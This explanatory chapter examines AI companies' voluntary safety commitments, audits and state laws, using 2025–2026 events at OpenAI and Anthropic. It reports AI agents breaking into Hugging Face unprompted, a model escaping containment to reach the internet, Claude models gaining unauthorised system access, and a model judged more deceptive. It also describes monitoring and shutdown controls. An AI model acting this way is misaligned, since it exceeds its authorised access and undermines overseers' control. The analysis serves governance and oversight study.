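In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies promised to share information about risks and to red-team their models, which means having people attack them to find faults. They also promised to protect model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy of a model. Other commitments covered rewards for outsiders who report flaws, labels for AI-generated sound and images, and research on risks such as bias.

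The first seven companies limited their promises to models more powerful than the best then available, so the promises did not cover products already in use. The White House also set up no way to check what the companies did.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety framework stating what level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published such frameworks in 2023.

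OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI will not release it until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions. These rules are more definite than a principle such as "AI should be safe", but the leaders who decide whether the risk is small enough are also responsible for releasing the product.

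### Which promises the companies could show they had kept

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They used only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two researchers answered every question independently and agreed on 75.6 per cent of the answers. The whole team settled the rest.

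| Company | Share of the 30 questions satisfied |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Adobe | 37% as printed, but probably 50% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was 53 per cent. The published averages are consistent with each other only if Adobe scored about 50 per cent. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Membership may have raised their scores, or companies that already took safety seriously may have been more likely to join.

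The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of those 11 hardly develop their own models, and a company may reasonably keep its defences secret, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published something about theirs. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws, at 34 per cent. This is harder to excuse, because people must know about a reward for it to attract reports.

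Results also varied by question. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to promote them, but only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real power. This fits what Ali, Christin and colleagues heard from ethics staff. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

A company may score low because it kept quiet about good work, or high because of things it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against it. For example, Meta earned the child protection point for its partnerships with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores are therefore good evidence of what companies disclosed, but weak evidence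 that the commitments changed their behaviour.

More disclosure would not fully solve this. In February 2025, OpenAI published an account of how it met its voluntary commitments, which mentions strict access controls, simulated break-ins and payments for reported flaws (OpenAI, 2025). A reader can check these measures against a list without learning whether they would stop a determined thief.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

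In its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic made an unusually demanding promise to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on.

The argument against pausing alone is serious, because if the most careful company stops and the others don't, the less careful ones will build the most powerful models. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and it made its promise to pause anyway. Any company that thinks it is more careful than its competitors can use the same argument, and most companies probably do think that. A promise to pause that lapses whenever competitors keep going protects the public only if somebody can get those competitors to stop.

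In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the February decision and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. They can hardly all have signed because they wanted Anthropic to pause, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many experts thought the February decision was wrong.

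Anthropic's old promise to pause in an emergency, even if sincere, did not ensure that its everyday safeguards worked. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models from helping to make biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The promise was still in force for most of the eleven months in which Anthropic failed to notice the problem.

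The public learned about the filters because Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). The company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports, but he writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming facts it did not have to disclose. So in 2026 Anthropic gave up a strong promise about its conduct while telling outsiders more about its failures. The added disclosure does not make up for giving up the promise, but critics need such information to make their case.

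### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards, its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it. Within weeks, safety experts quoted in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) argued that the models might already have crossed one of OpenAI's own red lines.

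OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the company's response on 18 August. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also extended its monitoring, which used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models. OpenAI wrote that the tighter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. These costs suggest that the company wanted more than good publicity.

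It is harder to say whether the *Preparedness Framework* caused the pause. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. The incident clearly came first, since OpenAI stopped running many of its models with internet-connected tools immediately afterwards. The framework probably had more effect on how OpenAI treated Astra. On 7 August OpenAI decided that the model might be Critical and then required monitoring whenever it used tools. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, which describes the stronger safeguards that followed.

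So the framework seems to have helped once the break-in had frightened people into paying attention. Without the break-in, OpenAI might have applied the same rule to Astra, or its leaders might have found the evidence inconclusive for another month. The framework had also proved inadequate in some ways. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical.

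A second pause followed another incident. On 20 September, a research model in a restricted training environment gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. A month earlier, OpenAI had written that staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert was top-priority, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

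OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also changed what it expects of researchers. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it. OpenAI admitted that a full safety case, the kind of structured argument used in aviation and nuclear power, was still an aspiration.

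The best evidence for internal standards is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company did so because the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* had found that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. The tests themselves gave OpenAI a reason to cancel a planned launch. But the decision came only days after the September incident, when any misbehaviour by a new model would have been especially embarrassing. OpenAI also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was fairly short.

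### Incidents, lawsuits and competitors

Legal and political pressure may have contributed to these decisions. The Senate was investigating the Hugging Face break-in by the time of the second pause. California didn't sue OpenAI over the break-in until November, too late to have caused either pause, but the company's lawyers could have anticipated such a lawsuit.

Competition mostly works against pausing. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, an AI-assisted summary from ai-today.org (2026), reports that OpenAI said its pause hurt it competitively and argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground. Anthropic gave a similar reason in February. OpenAI paused anyway, which counts against the view that competition makes restraint impossible. But its pause lasted weeks and came after its own models had attacked another company. Anthropic's old promise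 might have required a pause of unknown length before anything had gone wrong.

Anthropic did not pause in August as OpenAI did. According to Axios, it argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary. Yet on 30 July it had disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour, one of them a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The incidents are just about compatible with Anthropic's argument, because the models were being tested without their cybersecurity safeguards. But a company has to test its models in this way, so it needs safeguards that work during tests too.

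By September the heads of both companies were calling for slower development. If they slow down together, neither falls behind the other, but agreements between competitors can break competition law. TechSpot reports that the calls helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit. Companies may therefore need the government's help to keep a promise, even when they all want to keep it.

None of this shows how much harm the pauses prevented, because nobody can count the break-ins that would have happened without them. The September incident also occurred despite the measures taken in August.

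### Outside reviewers and their terms

Outsiders can judge these promises only if the companies give them access. The reviewer with the most access is METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. In May 2026, it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that models automating research and development posed very little catastrophic risk (METR, 2026).

METR's verdict on the August report was more favourable, but not very reassuring. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than on the quality of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".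 If the risk is low because models are weak, it will rise as they become more capable unless the safeguards also improve.

The terms of three recent reviews differed considerably:

| Review | What the reviewers could examine | The company's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry into OpenAI's July incident | Seven agreed questions, over six days at OpenAI's offices, without querying the main model involved | Could redact non-public information |
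| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October | Anthropic's internal version of the risk report | Could redact any part or veto publication |
| METR on the speed of AI research at Anthropic, November | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews, over 11 weeks | Could redact non-public information |

Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, although it could have blocked all of it. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may well be true, and reviewers who see more confidential information will have more to leave out. But readers have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing the main reasons for them. METR could still disclose that Anthropic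 had redacted evidence and say whether its findings depended on it.

METR's companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), addressed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning of AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by July. Two well-informed groups could therefore disagree, on much the same evidence, about whether the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic had also revised the threshold since its February report. Unlike the Indian limit on particulate matter, this threshold is set by the company under review.

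In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced closer access for evaluators. Anthropic had recently signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that the company cannot veto their reports, though it can require some redactions. In November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

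Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges the social ties. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staffing of the November assessment at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR received free use of Anthropic's models for the assessment but no payment, so it did not depend on a fee as the auditors of New York's hiring tools do.

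Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published its terms, and the lack of a veto in those terms answers part of the criticism. But Anthropic had compared the arrangement to supervisors who work inside banks, and a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. In Burnat and Davidson's model, independent audits reduced harm because the vendor could not control the auditors' access, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI can still control it.

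How much access reviewers need depends on what they are looking for. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how far they could see inside a model, how many questions they could ask it, and how much computing power they had. When measuring a gap between two groups, the auditors benefited more from extra data and computing power than from seeing inside the model. They needed to see inside to catch a developer who passed off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. An auditor of the bank's loan model might therefore manage without seeing inside it, given plenty of test applications and an honest bank. Expertise matters too, as Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, points out in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).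 She adds that tests should be repeatable, but this is difficult when only six people may run them.

### State laws on frontier AI

Three American states have started to make these voluntary practices mandatory. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the laws of all three, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers the new audit requirement.

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements for large developers |
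|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, and annual independent audits from 2028 |

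California also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and to explain any important change within 30 days, though they can still weaken those frameworks. The law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, and a similar law covering ethical principles would not have stopped Google from deleting its pledge on weapons. But under such laws, breaking either promise while it was still in force would have been a legal matter.

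Companies can decide which of their promises to put in the legally required document. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the California law and the EU's AI Act, and kept its *Preparedness Framework* as a separate, voluntary document. A promise that appears only in the voluntary document may be much harder to enforce.

California's SB 53 also failed to cover the most serious incident of the summer, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. As Goyal and colleagues explain, OpenAI did not have to report it. The law defines critical safety incidents narrowly, in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The agents were taking part in an evaluation, so the definition excluded their behaviour even though it affected another company.

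Illinois goes furthest because it will require independent audits of every large developer each year. Their effect will depend largely on who chooses and pays the auditors, and on what happens after a bad report. New York City also required annual independent audits of hiring tools, but the requirement produced very few.

These laws will do little for the woman the bank refused. They mainly cover catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon, rather than harms like a lender using a frontier model to reject women unfairly. She still has to rely on the laws against discrimination.

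### Can rules keep up?

Many people doubt, with good evidence, that such rules can keep pace with the technology. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though Bot Mutiny notes that METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Illinois's first audits are more than a year away and will cover models that legislators had not seen when they passed the law. OpenAI had to rewrite its framework after less than three years, even though the people who wrote it were building the technology.

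A rule that names a particular test or limits computing power can become obsolete within months, but a duty to report break-ins, admit inspectors or follow one's own published plan doesn't depend on how the latest model works. The gap in SB 53 is partly a failure of foresight, since few legislators in 2025 would have expected a test to end in an attack on another company. Now that one has, they could close the gap by deleting the exception for evaluations, which wouldn't require understanding any new model.

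OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments not to wait for perfect rules, but to agree on safeguards now, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as capabilities grow. A company that wants to influence the rules has an interest in saying this, and frequent revision gives lobbyists more chances to weaken them. It is still better advice than leaving safeguards to the companies until the technology settles down, which may not happen.

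A company can change its own rules much faster than a legislature can change the law. OpenAI extended its monitoring within weeks of the July break-in. But Anthropic could drop its promise to pause just as easily, so speed does not always benefit the public. California's approach partly combines company rules with legislation. The company writes the technical details and can update them, while the law requires it to publish and follow them.

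The objection also depends on the speed of AI development being fixed, but OpenAI's two pauses showed that a company can slow its own work. If safeguards are falling behind, a rule can require developers to wait for them. OpenAI now proposes a similar rule for the whole industry, under which developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. It wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but it has not said where the threshold should be or what a developer would have to do to pass.
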